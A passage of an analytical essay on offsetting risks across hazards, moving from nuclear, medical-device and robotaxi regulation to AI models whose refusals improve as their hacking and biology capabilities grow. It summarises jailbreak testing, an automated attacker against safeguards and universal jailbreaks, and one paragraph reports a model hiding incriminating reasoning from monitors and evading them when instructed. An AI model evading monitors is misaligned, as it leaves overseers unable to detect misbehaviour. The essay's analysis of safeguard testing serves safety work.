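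Even related changes cannot always offset each other. The NRC does not want owners to offset an increase in risk from fairly likely events, such as a burst steam generator tube, with a decrease in risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. One good reason is the estimates may not be equally realistic. Analysts usually study smaller contributions in less detail and make more pessimistic assumptions about them. Suppose an owner claims 6 fewer core damage accidents per million reactor-years from earthquakes and accepts 4 more from burst tubes. If the earthquake figures were three times too high, the true reduction would be only 2, and the combined changes would make the plant more dangerous.

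An owner also can't undo part of an approved bundle of changes without reconsidering the rest. If it later wants to remove the generator, it must address whether the reduced pump testing would still be acceptable.

### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

Under ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019), the international standard for medical device risk management, manufacturers judge risk at two levels. The manufacturer sets its criteria in advance. For each hazardous situation, it estimates the risk, reduces it where necessary and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. It then weighs the device's overall residual risk against its medical benefits.

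Suppose a software update for an insulin pump prevents ten dangerous underdoses a year but causes two dangerous overdoses. If an overdose is as harmful as an underdose, the update makes the pump safer overall. The manufacturer must still compare the risk of overdose with its criterion for that risk and, if the risk exceeds the criterion, look for ways to reduce it.

As an exception, if a risk remains unacceptable and reducing it further is impracticable, the manufacturer may consider whether the benefits of using the device outweigh that risk. This could allow an insulin pump's manufacturer to offset overdoses against prevented underdoses, because preventing underdoses is part of the pump's purpose. But the manufacturer can make this argument only after looking for a practicable way to prevent the overdoses.

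Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants, likewise requires both the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. The developer must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

Neither text sets a numerical cap or requires every hazard to stay at its previous level. A new version may make one hazard worse if the result is still acceptable, and the developer often judges that itself. This limit is weak unless someone outside the company examines the criteria.

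Judging each hazard separately is particularly useful under the AI Act, because the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Rail companies can convert injuries into fractions of a death, but there is no accepted way to add an unfair rejection to a leak of an applicant's medical history. To claim that total harm had fallen, a developer would have to make up the relative weights of the two harms.

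The duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. General-purpose AI models have separate duties and their own code of practice.

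### Exemptions and recalls in American vehicle law

American carmakers must meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver. Under section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code, the road safety regulator NHTSA can grant a temporary exemption on any of four grounds. One covers a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard it departs from, which compares like with like. Another, much closer to GAME, applies when the standards would prevent a manufacturer from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of non-exempt vehicles.

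In 2020, NHTSA used the overall ground to exempt Nuro's R2X, a small driverless vehicle without seats, from certain requirements on mirrors, windscreens and reversing cameras. Zoox applied on the same ground in August 2025 for a robotaxi that carries passengers. NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026), the notice inviting public comments, gives the brake pedal as an example, which the vehicle lacks because no human will drive it. NHTSA must also find that an exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the aims of the law.

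NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and crash protection. It runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

#### What the overall comparison leaves out

Read literally, the law would let a manufacturer offset a weaker windscreen with better brakes. Zoox may not have needed such an offset. The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* reports that Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the vehicle's systems exceed the equivalent performance requirements.

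The comparison also barely measures how well the software drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement that no performance requirements exist for an automated system that replaces a driver, and that the agency cannot demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. Regulators can ask whether the robotaxi stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, but on this reading they cannot ask whether it notices pedestrians as reliably as a person would.

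Some of the risks opponents raise are hard to include in the comparison. TTD, a federation of American transport unions, argued that the vehicle's reliance on software and remote systems creates cybersecurity risks that in many ways exceed those of cars with human drivers. A hacker who took control of a fleet could cause a disaster that nobody would foresee by comparing brakes and mirrors. But the added risk defeats a claim of equal overall safety only if it outweighs any gains, and nobody has a crash record from which to estimate it.

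NHTSA deals with the software mainly through conditions. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists several. Trained remote staff must always be available, the robotaxis may not operate in adverse weather, and children under eight may not ride alone. Zoox must also report software changes and incidents, and be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation.

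#### Recalls for a single defect

A different part of the same law requires the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the problem when a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk. NHTSA can excuse the manufacturer if the defect has no real effect on safety, but not because of a good overall record.

Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA generally applies this test to individual features, considering how severe and likely the harm is, how useful the product is, and whether a better design is feasible. Banning a whole vehicle because of its overall crash rate would greatly expand the regulator's usual approach. It has overseen recalls for specific behaviour, such as Tesla software that let cars pass stop signs without coming to a complete halt.

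They compare this with negligence law. A drunk driver who runs a red light and causes a crash is guilty despite 40 previous years of perfect driving, although that record may affect the sentence. They want the same principle to apply to automated driving, so that a fleet that halved road deaths would still be responsible for a death it caused by ignoring a signal.

Zoox went through both procedures in July 2026. That month, Morrison told developers to fix a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. Zoox then recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles for a software update because the vehicles might not detect heavy smoke, The Straits Times reports. Zoox received the exemption at the end of the month. The two decisions are consistent because a vehicle can be as safe as others overall and still have a defect worth fixing.

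However, neither procedure requires the software to cause less total harm than human drivers, as Germany's ethics commission would. A robotaxi with many small weaknesses, none serious enough for a recall, could crash more often than human drivers and still keep its exemption unless NHTSA changed or withdrew it. NHTSA is developing performance standards for automated driving that might close this gap.

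### Risk subsidy

A total can also hide which part of a product is responsible for a gain. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet of automated vehicles with 10 per cent fewer deaths than ordinary cars. All of the improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The automated driving itself makes each vehicle more dangerous than it would be with a human driver and the same emergency braking. They call this a risk subsidy, because the safety gain from the braking offsets the harm that the automation adds.

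Noah Goodall estimated that early users of a driver-assistance feature had 11 per cent more crashes with it on than with it off, after adjustment. The cars still seemed much safer than the average American car, which had fewer safety features. Goodall had sparse data, so the figure is a reason to check other systems rather than a general estimate for automation.

Suppose automatic braking prevents 30 per cent of crashes and the automation then adds 11 per cent.

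| Car | Crashes over the same distance |
|---|---|
| Older car without automatic braking | 100 |
| New car with automatic braking, person driving | 70 |
| New car with automatic braking, automation on | 78 |

An advertisement could truthfully claim that the automated car has 22 per cent fewer crashes than the older one. But its owner would be safer with the automation off. In general, if the brakes prevent a share *a* of crashes and the automation raises the remainder by a share *b*, the package looks safer than the older car as long as

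(1 − *a*) × (1 + *b*) < 1, or *b* < *a*/(1 − *a*)

With *a* at 0.3, the automation could add almost 43 per cent more crashes before the package lost its advantage.

The NRC's preference for related changes might not catch this, since brakes and automated driving are both meant to prevent collisions, but its requirement that an owner quantify each change in a bundle would. It is more useful to ask whether the gain depends on the added hazard. A carmaker can sell the brakes without the automation, so the brakes are a poor justification for the automation.

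The hypothetical driverless metro also has a risk subsidy, because most of its safety improvement comes from platform screens, which could be installed without removing staff from the trains. The next table adds two alternatives, with risks in deaths per billion passenger-km, on the assumption that attendants watch the doors and lead evacuations as effectively as drivers did.

| Type of accident | Old metro | Old metro with screens | Automatic trains with screens and attendants | New driverless metro |
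|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Falls from the platform | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Door trapping | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

The new metro is safer than the old one but much more dangerous than the old one with screens. The city might need automatic control if drivers can't stop precisely enough to line up the train with the screen doors, but it still wouldn't need to remove the attendants. The attendants may cost more than the city can afford, but running without them adds 3.5 deaths per billion passenger-km, which the comparison with the old metro doesn't show.

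### Five tests applied to the metro

These rules and the French ones reduce to five tests. The limits in the table, in deaths per billion passenger-km, are illustrative, and none of the regulators has set them.

| Test | Similar existing rule | Limit chosen for the metro | New driverless metro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | GAME, US exemptions | At most 7.0 | 6.0, passes |
| Cap per hazard | ISO 14971, AI Act | No hazard may add more than 1.0 | Doors add 2.0 and fires 1.5, fails |
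| No new dominant hazard | NRC | No hazard that grows may exceed a third of the old total, or 2.3 | Doors reach 3.0, fails |
| Related changes | NRC | Gains from driverless operation must cover the harm it adds | Gain of 1.0 against 3.5 added, fails |
| Separate severity classes | French rail guidance | Collective accidents may not exceed 2.0 | 2.5, fails |

The test for a dominant hazard uses a share of the old total because using the new total would penalise improvements elsewhere. If the city eliminated all collisions, door accidents would make up a larger share of the new total without becoming more common.

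For related changes, the table treats automatic control and the removal of staff as one change, so fewer collisions count in favour of the combined change. A stricter assessor could separate the two, since automatic trains can still carry attendants. Removing the staff would then have no safety gain.

The new metro passes only the test on total deaths. It could pass the others with better door sensors, which would reduce door deaths to 1.5, and with remote evacuation that fails one time in thirty instead of one in ten, which would reduce fire deaths to 0.5. The combined increase in door and fire deaths would then be 1.0, equal to the reduction in collision deaths from automatic control. The total would be 3.5, the same as for the old metro with screens.

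The original design would pass the per-hazard test if the cap were 2.0. Even with a cap of 1.0, a developer could split door accidents into trapped coats and trapped bags, each adding 1.0, and pass without making the doors any safer. The authority therefore has to fix both the caps and the list of hazards before it sees the forecast.

### Changes that save lives but fail a test

Any of the four additional tests can block an improvement. If the city can't afford better doors and keeps its old metro, one more person dies per billion passenger-km than would on the new one. If the NRC rejects the hypothetical bundle and the owner gives up, the plant stays at 30 core damage accidents per million reactor-years instead of falling to 28.

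Dalton makes the same complaint about vehicle standards in *Comments of the R Street Institute in RFC on Zoox Petition*, arguing that regulators should focus on outcomes rather than prescribe designs, and that deployment under exemptions would provide the data for better standards. This is a good argument against requiring a brake pedal in a car that nobody drives, but it is less persuasive against limits on a particular harm, such as deaths in fires, because that harm is itself an outcome.

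The NRC acknowledges that a more generous policy is possible in theory, but it chose a stricter one because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. The metro example shows why this caution is useful. The new metro's original design is forecast to cause 4.5 deaths per billion passenger-km from doors and fires. If the true figure is more than 22 per cent higher, the new metro is more dangerous than the old one, and two sound methods can easily differ by more than that. The forecast for the redesigned metro is 2.0, and the true figure would have to be 2.75 times as high to eliminate its advantage over the old metro.

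However, uncertainty is a better argument for a safety margin than for any particular cap. If the authority had reliable upper bounds for every hazard, it could use them in the total and would need separate limits less. Caps are most useful when nobody can calculate a credible bound, which is common for new hazards. The separate limit on collective accidents needs another justification, because the metro would fail it even if every figure were exact.

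A regulator can also reject a bundle without losing its benefits. The plant's owner can install the generator and keep testing the pumps, which would reduce the total to 25 instead of 28. This isn't possible if the owner can pay for the generator only with the money it saves on testing. The two changes are then financially linked even if they have no engineering connection, and a regulator that ignored the link could make the plant less safe. The owner should have to prove the link, though, because it is easy to claim.

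Some of these regulators allow for such cases. The NRC has discretion near its numerical limits, and ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer weigh an unacceptable risk against medical benefits. A failed test can therefore lead to closer examination instead of automatic rejection. But a regulator under pressure may waive a limit whenever a popular project exceeds it. Conditions and an expiry date reduce the harm from a mistake in either direction. Zoox can start carrying paying passengers, subject to state and local approval, but it will need a new exemption or revised standards to deploy more of these vehicles after July 2028. By then, NHTSA will have two years of incident reports.

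## AI models that refuse more but know more dangerous things

Suppose a developer releases an AI model that refuses more often than its predecessor to help people cause deliberate harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The new model is also better at programming and biology, so its help is more useful to anyone who gets it. The developer may believe that the extra refusals offset the extra knowledge.

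A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it declines, so it measures what the model will say. A capability test measures what the model could help with, and developers often switch off the model's safeguards first so that refusals don't hide its abilities. Neither measure gives the risk by itself. For example, a model that answers every question about weapons poses little danger if its answers are useless.

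### A formula for misuse

A simple formula connects the two measures:

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *u* × *s*

Here *N* is the number of people who try to misuse the model, and *p* is the chance that each gets help from it. The uplift, *u*, is how much that help raises a person's chance of causing the harm, and *s* is the harm's severity. Refusal rates are evidence about *p*, and capability tests are evidence about *u*.

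In an invented example, 1,000 people a year each ask a model once for help with an attack that would kill 100 people. The old model answers 10 per cent of these requests, and each answer adds 1 in 1,000 to the person's chance of success. The new model answers only 1 per cent, but each answer adds 5 in 1,000. The old model therefore causes 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 100 = 10 expected deaths a year, and the new one causes 5.

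Now suppose each person keeps trying. If the model answers a single request with probability *a*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer in *k* attempts is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

| Attempts per person | Chance of help, old → new | Expected deaths, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% → 1% | 10 → 5 |
| 19 | 86% → 17% | 86 → 87 |
| 300 | almost 100% → 95% | 100 → 475 |

The new model halves the expected harm from people who ask once, but multiplies it by about 4.8 for people who make 300 attempts. Nearly all of the people who make 300 attempts get an answer from either model, and the new model's answers are five times as useful. The expected harm is the same for both models at about 19 attempts.

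Whether the new model is worse overall therefore depends on how many times each person asks. If everyone asks either once or 300 times, the new model is worse when more than about 1.3 per cent of people ask 300 times. These persistent people are probably also more likely to carry out an attack, which would lower that threshold.

The assumption of independent attempts is pessimistic. If a model always answers one kind of request in a hundred and always refuses the others, repeating a refused request leaves the chance of help at 1 per cent. For someone who varies their requests, the chance will be between 1 and 95 per cent. The developer can also limit the number of attempts. If it closed every account after 20 harmful requests, expected deaths from the new model would fall from 475 to 91, slightly fewer than from the old model without a limit. This works only if people can't easily open new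 accounts.

A serious attack may also require many answers. If it needs ten, and the person makes 300 attempts at each, the chance of getting all ten from the new model is about 60 per cent. If the person asks for each only once, the chance is practically zero. Refusals therefore protect much better against casual misuse than against a determined project.

### Refusals and capability in recent models

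Anthropic, an American AI company, publishes both measures in its system cards, the testing reports that accompany its major releases. To measure refusals, it sends a model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counts the responses that don't help with the harm. A response that steers the user towards something safe counts as harmless even if it isn't an outright refusal.

One of Anthropic's capability tests asks a model to turn known flaws in an old version of Firefox into working attacks, called exploits. The figures below come from its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. The models are listed in order of release. Opus is a less capable line than Mythos.

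| Model | Harmless responses | Trials with a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 95.9% | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.5% | 8.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 94.7% | 98.0% |

Harmful responses fell from 4.1 per cent for Mythos Preview to 2.9 per cent for Mythos 5, then rose to 5.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Exploits became more common at both steps. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, both measures got worse, so there was no improvement in refusals to offset the increase in exploits.

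The harmless rates in the table come from the models without extra protection. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the model also receives a system prompt, which gives it standing instructions that include safety rules. There, the share of harmful responses was 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 per cent for Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic changes its test questions slightly between releases, so small differences mean little, but the system prompt clearly affects the rate more than the choice of model does.

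The overall refusal rate also combines different hazards. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model often refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. Anthropic grades these responses strictly, and many discouraged drug use. A model could improve its average by handling drug questions better while becoming more willing to help with weapons. In longer conversations, Mythos 5.1 without added safeguards did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons, although the two were comparable overall. A claim that more refusals offset greater knowledge of weapons therefore needs a refusal rate for weapons questions specifically.

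A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for harmless responses, so developers also test how often it refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 refused none of these questions without a system prompt and 0.34 per cent of them on Claude.ai, so its good score for harmless responses there does not come from refusing indiscriminately.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

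Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned in training. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners who defend important software, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a capable model to the public.

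Fable 5's main additional safeguard is a set of classifiers, automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests in areas such as hacking and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In a separate hacking test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does.

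This makes the classifiers responsible for almost the entire offset. If they miss a share *m* of attempts, and the Firefox results are a fair guide, the public model's success rate is

(1 − *m*) × 8.8% + *m* × 88.4%

To double the rate for Opus 4.8, the classifiers would have to miss about 11 per cent of attempts. At the miss rate in the hacking test, 3 in 410, the result would be 9.4 per cent. But those 410 attempts came from a capability test, in which nobody was trying to hide anything from the classifiers.

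Anthropic also built an automated attacker that tries to get a protected model to complete simple hacking tasks. It succeeded on 57 per cent of tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent with Fable 5. A very rough estimate of risk multiplies this success rate, taken as the chance that the model helps, by the model's Firefox score, taken as a stand-in for uplift. This gives 0.57 × 0.088 = 0.050 for Opus 4.8 and 0.05 × 0.884 = 0.044 for Fable 5. On this estimate, an elevenfold improvement in safeguards barely offsets a tenfold increase in capability.

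The calculation may overstate the risk from Fable 5, because some of the tasks it completed were simple ones with legitimate uses, and its classifiers might stop a serious attack more reliably. It may also understate the risk, because skilled people can find weaknesses that an automated attacker does not. Still, the calculation shows that 5 per cent, which would be excellent for a model no more capable than Opus 4.8, leaves little room for error in one that writes ten times as many working exploits.

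The September release did not repeat the improvement. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as resistant to the automated attacker as Fable 5, while the underlying model's exploit rate rose from 88.4 to 98.0 per cent. That increase is small, but better safeguards did not offset it.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reports that Astra resists attempts to get around its safeguards significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones.

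The public cannot use all of that capability. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws but won't create exploits, and that OpenAI will eventually let trusted users create them. OpenAI relies on trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse. As with Fable 5, the offset depends on both the model's own behaviour and the safeguards around it.

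Astra's safety results also include an offset between fewer flags for misbehaviour and harder monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But it is also less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which some of OpenAI's monitors read, so poorer detection could explain part of the fall in flags. It probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because OpenAI found Astra evading monitors mainly in tests that instructed it to do so, and other tests also suggest that it behaves better. Still, a developer should partly discount a drop in detected misbehaviour when the new model is harder to monitor.

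### How much the help is worth

Exploits are relatively easy to test, because a program can check whether they work. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps people build a working biological weapon, so estimates of uplift in biology depend on written plans, harmless substitute tasks and expert opinion.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, though it is not fully certain of this. It judged that the model could not replace the world's leading specialists in work on new kinds of weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It expects that Mythos 5 without safeguards could speed up well-resourced expert teams and make them more likely to succeed.

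The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to produce a plan with Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

If specialist knowledge made no difference, general biologists would take both top places one time in five, so the result doesn't show that they were better. It is more worrying as a sign that the model had closed the gap between the two groups, but every team had the model, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.

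Experts who tried to plan attacks with the models also found serious weaknesses. Mythos 5 produced over-optimistic plans, made calculation errors and rarely produced new ideas. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no better than Mythos 5, and one chemist scored its usefulness at zero.

#### Trials with a comparison group

A trial can measure uplift more directly by giving some people a model and others only the internet. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had Anthropic's model, Claude, without its safeguards. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recorded no such trial by any of the six other developers it examined.

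Someone with a good plan may still lack the laboratory skill to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. The researchers registered their plan before the trial and had independent judges assess the results. On the main measure, novices with AI models did not do significantly better than those without.

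This is good evidence against assuming that a model with a high score on a biology test will make novices dangerous. If the uplift *u* is close to zero, so is the expected harm, no matter how often the model answers. But a null result does not establish that the uplift is zero. Suppose that in a trial, four of 75 people succeed at a difficult task without a model, and eight of 75 succeed with one. The model may have doubled the success rate, but a gap of that size would often occur by chance.

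The trial also used models from mid-2025 and novice participants, so it provides little evidence of how much Mythos 5 would help a trained biologist, which is the case Anthropic found hardest to judge. With results this uncertain, a developer can reasonably install safeguards before anyone has demonstrated uplift. Anthropic did so in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, when it could not rule out a dangerous level of help, according to its *System card* (2025).

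### When the offset disappears

An AI model's knowledge can be separated from its safeguards, as the existence of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 demonstrates, whereas a driverless car's better brakes stay in the same car as its new hazards. Developers also routinely make "helpful-only" versions of their models for testing, without the training to refuse.

#### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run such a model privately, where the developer's classifiers and account bans don't apply. Users can also train the model further until it stops refusing, which takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

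In the invented example, publication makes *p* close to 1 for anyone with the necessary skill and equipment. Expected deaths are then 100 for the old model and 500 for the new one, whatever their refusal rates. If the old model was available only through the developer's service and everyone asked once, publishing the new one raises expected deaths from 10 to 500.

A developer cannot recall published weights from every computer that holds a copy, whereas Zoox can stop its fleet if it discovers a dangerous fault. A developer who wants to publish weights should therefore leave refusals out of the offset and judge the model by what it can do without them. The developer might still argue that equally capable models are already public, an argument that several safety frameworks accept in some form.

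#### Stolen weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can also use it without safeguards. Anthropic thinks that a very sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It does not believe that such states are currently prioritizing this.

Even a small chance of a leak can cancel an offset. Suppose everyone in the invented example asks once, but each model has the same chance of leaking to all 1,000 people at the start of the year. The new model is then worse overall if that chance exceeds about 1.2 per cent. A state that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so fewer people would have it, but they would be much better at using it. Better refusals don't protect against a leak or a theft, so the developer's security has to improve along with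 the model's abilities.

#### Failures that affect many users at once

A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. A "universal" jailbreak works for most or all tasks in a field, rather than only one. If someone publishes one, thousands of people can use it on the same day, much as one defective software update can affect every car in a fleet.

Suppose the new model in the invented example has no working safeguards for one week. About 19 of the 1,000 people who try to misuse it each year would normally do so that week. If it helps all of them, expected deaths are 19 × 0.005 × 100, or about 10, which is twice as many as in the rest of the year if each person asks only once. News of the jailbreak would probably attract more people. The speed of the repair therefore matters as much as the usual refusal rate, even if that rate looks excellent in the other 51 weeks.

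Tests of Fable 5's safeguards produced mixed but fairly encouraging results. Within a few hours, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual hacking questions. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. The institute warned that its testing time was short and said its work was continuing.

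In a public competition with similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, participants made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and no universal jailbreak. The rule of three does not give a reliable upper bound here, because the attempts were not independent and future attackers may use quite different methods. Participants also could not automate their attempts on a large scale, as a real attacker might.

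Refusal rates for separate requests can also miss harm that comes from using several tools together. One company spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and got no complete exploit from it alone. In four sessions, however, its testers obtained one with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results alone, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. If they cannot, testing either model alone would underestimate the risk.

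### Removing the knowledge instead

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing certain documents from its training data or not having it practice certain tasks. In the formula, this lowers *u*, while refusals and classifiers lower *p*. The protection from lowering *u* therefore remains, at least at first, when someone steals the weights, publishes a jailbreak or trains the model to stop refusing.

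In the invented example, if filtering kept the new model's uplift at the old level of 1 in 1,000, publishing its weights would lead to 100 expected deaths instead of 500. The developer would no longer need an offset for that hazard, because it would not have grown.

Anthropic's Opus 5 gives some idea of how far avoiding certain training can limit a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the card, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model matches or beats the larger models on many evaluations but is weaker at attacking computers and in dangerous areas of biology, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Its Firefox exploit rate was 52 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for Mythos 5.

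Opus 5 is also cheaper and faster and differs in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. And 52 per cent is still six times the rate for Opus 4.8. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, so a developer would find it hard to remove a model's hacking ability without making the model worse at ordinary work. Filtering seems more promising where an attack requires specialised facts that few legitimate users need, as in parts of virology.

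A user can also restore filtered knowledge by giving the model the missing documents, letting it search the internet or training it on new material. A model that is good at general biology may work out some of what its developer removed. Each route takes effort and knowledge, which would stop many novices but perhaps not a state laboratory.

Filtering out dangerous knowledge also prevents a developer from giving different people different access to it. Anthropic can offer Mythos 5 to vetted biologists and security teams because the knowledge is in the weights and only the safeguards differ. If Anthropic had filtered that knowledge out, a vaccine researcher would lose it too, unless the company trained a second model. Filtering is most attractive to developers who plan to publish their weights, because they can't rely on access controls anyway.

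### The case for accepting the exchange

Better safeguards can lower total misuse even as models improve. Most people who send a harmful request may give up after one refusal, in which case the formula favours the new model. A developer that monitors its users can also ban persistent ones, so that few reach the 300 attempts on which the worst result depends.

This benefit depends on what happens to the old model, because people who want to misuse AI can choose between it and the new one. In the invented example, someone who plans to ask only once does better with the old model, which has a 10 per cent chance of answering, even though its answer is less useful. If the developer keeps both models available, that person can stay with the old one while a persistent person moves to the new one, so releasing the better-protected model adds risk without removing any. The developer gets the full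 benefit only by withdrawing the old model or giving it the new safeguards.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* points out that Astra's abilities can strengthen defences as well as enable attacks. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it before a criminal finds it.

Suppose a new model lets attackers exploit 30 more flaws a year but also helps defenders fix 100, including 40 that attackers would otherwise have exploited. The model prevents 10 more attacks a year than it causes. But if half the affected organisations install the fixes too late, defenders prevent only 20 attacks, and the model leads to a net increase of 10 attacks a year. The same capability can therefore be good or bad overall, depending on how quickly people update their software.

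Developers can shift this balance by choosing what to block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the readable version of a program that its owners normally have. Its classifiers block it from doing the same in compiled programs, which an attacker is more likely to need. Fable 5.1 also blocks far less defensive programming than Fable 5 did. Anthropic launched Fable 5 quickly with deliberately broad classifiers, which stopped some legitimate security work as well as attacks.

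Giving defenders access first also helps. Mythos 5's partners could search their own software for flaws with the full model while the public had only Fable 5. This head start is useful when a fix takes days or weeks. It helps much less in biology, where a new vaccine can take many months to develop and distribute, so the benefits to defenders justify less additional risk there than in computer security.

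## How AI safety frameworks treat the exchange

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take before releasing a model that has them. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind allow some offsets, mostly between a model's capabilities and its safeguards within one domain, but they don't decide whether to release a model by comparing total harm before and after, as a rule like GAME would.

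### An invented update

Suppose a developer updates a model so that it answers half as many harmful requests. Suppose also that its help becomes three times as useful for cyberattacks and, because the developer filtered the training data, half as useful for biological weapons. By the misuse formula, expected harm from cyberattacks rises by half (3 × ½ = 1.5), and expected harm from biological misuse falls by three-quarters (½ × ½ = ¼).

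| Expected harm per year | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | $400 million | $600 million |
| Biological misuse | 12 deaths | 3 deaths |

These figures are averages over rare disasters. Twelve expected deaths could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 12,000 people.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse in that category before release, and lower risk in another category doesn't remove the requirement.

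Suppose the old model was above the High threshold for biology but below it for cybersecurity, and the new model is above both thresholds. OpenAI would then require High-standard safeguards against cyberattacks, even though expected deaths from biological misuse had fallen by nine.

The extra refusals don't help the new model stay below the threshold, because OpenAI tests capability on a version that almost never refuses. They count at the next step, when a group of OpenAI leaders judges the residual risk from the model's capability and safeguards together. Better refusals can therefore offset greater knowledge of hacking. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical limit, so the leaders could accept the increase from $400 million to $600 million.

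Even within cybersecurity, excellent refusals can't make up for poor protection of a model's weights. A model at the High level also needs security controls against theft and, before large-scale use inside OpenAI, safeguards against the model causing harm on its own initiative.

OpenAI also limits the framework to "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the update prevented a billion dollars of online fraud spread over many small cases, that gain would not count. The effect resembles the French ban on using a reduction in individual accidents to offset an increase in collective ones.

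Thresholds are more permissive of increases in risk that stay below them. If the model's help with cyberattacks had tripled but stayed just under the High threshold, the framework would not have required any new cyber safeguards. Norway's ceilings for each type of petroleum accident have the same weakness.

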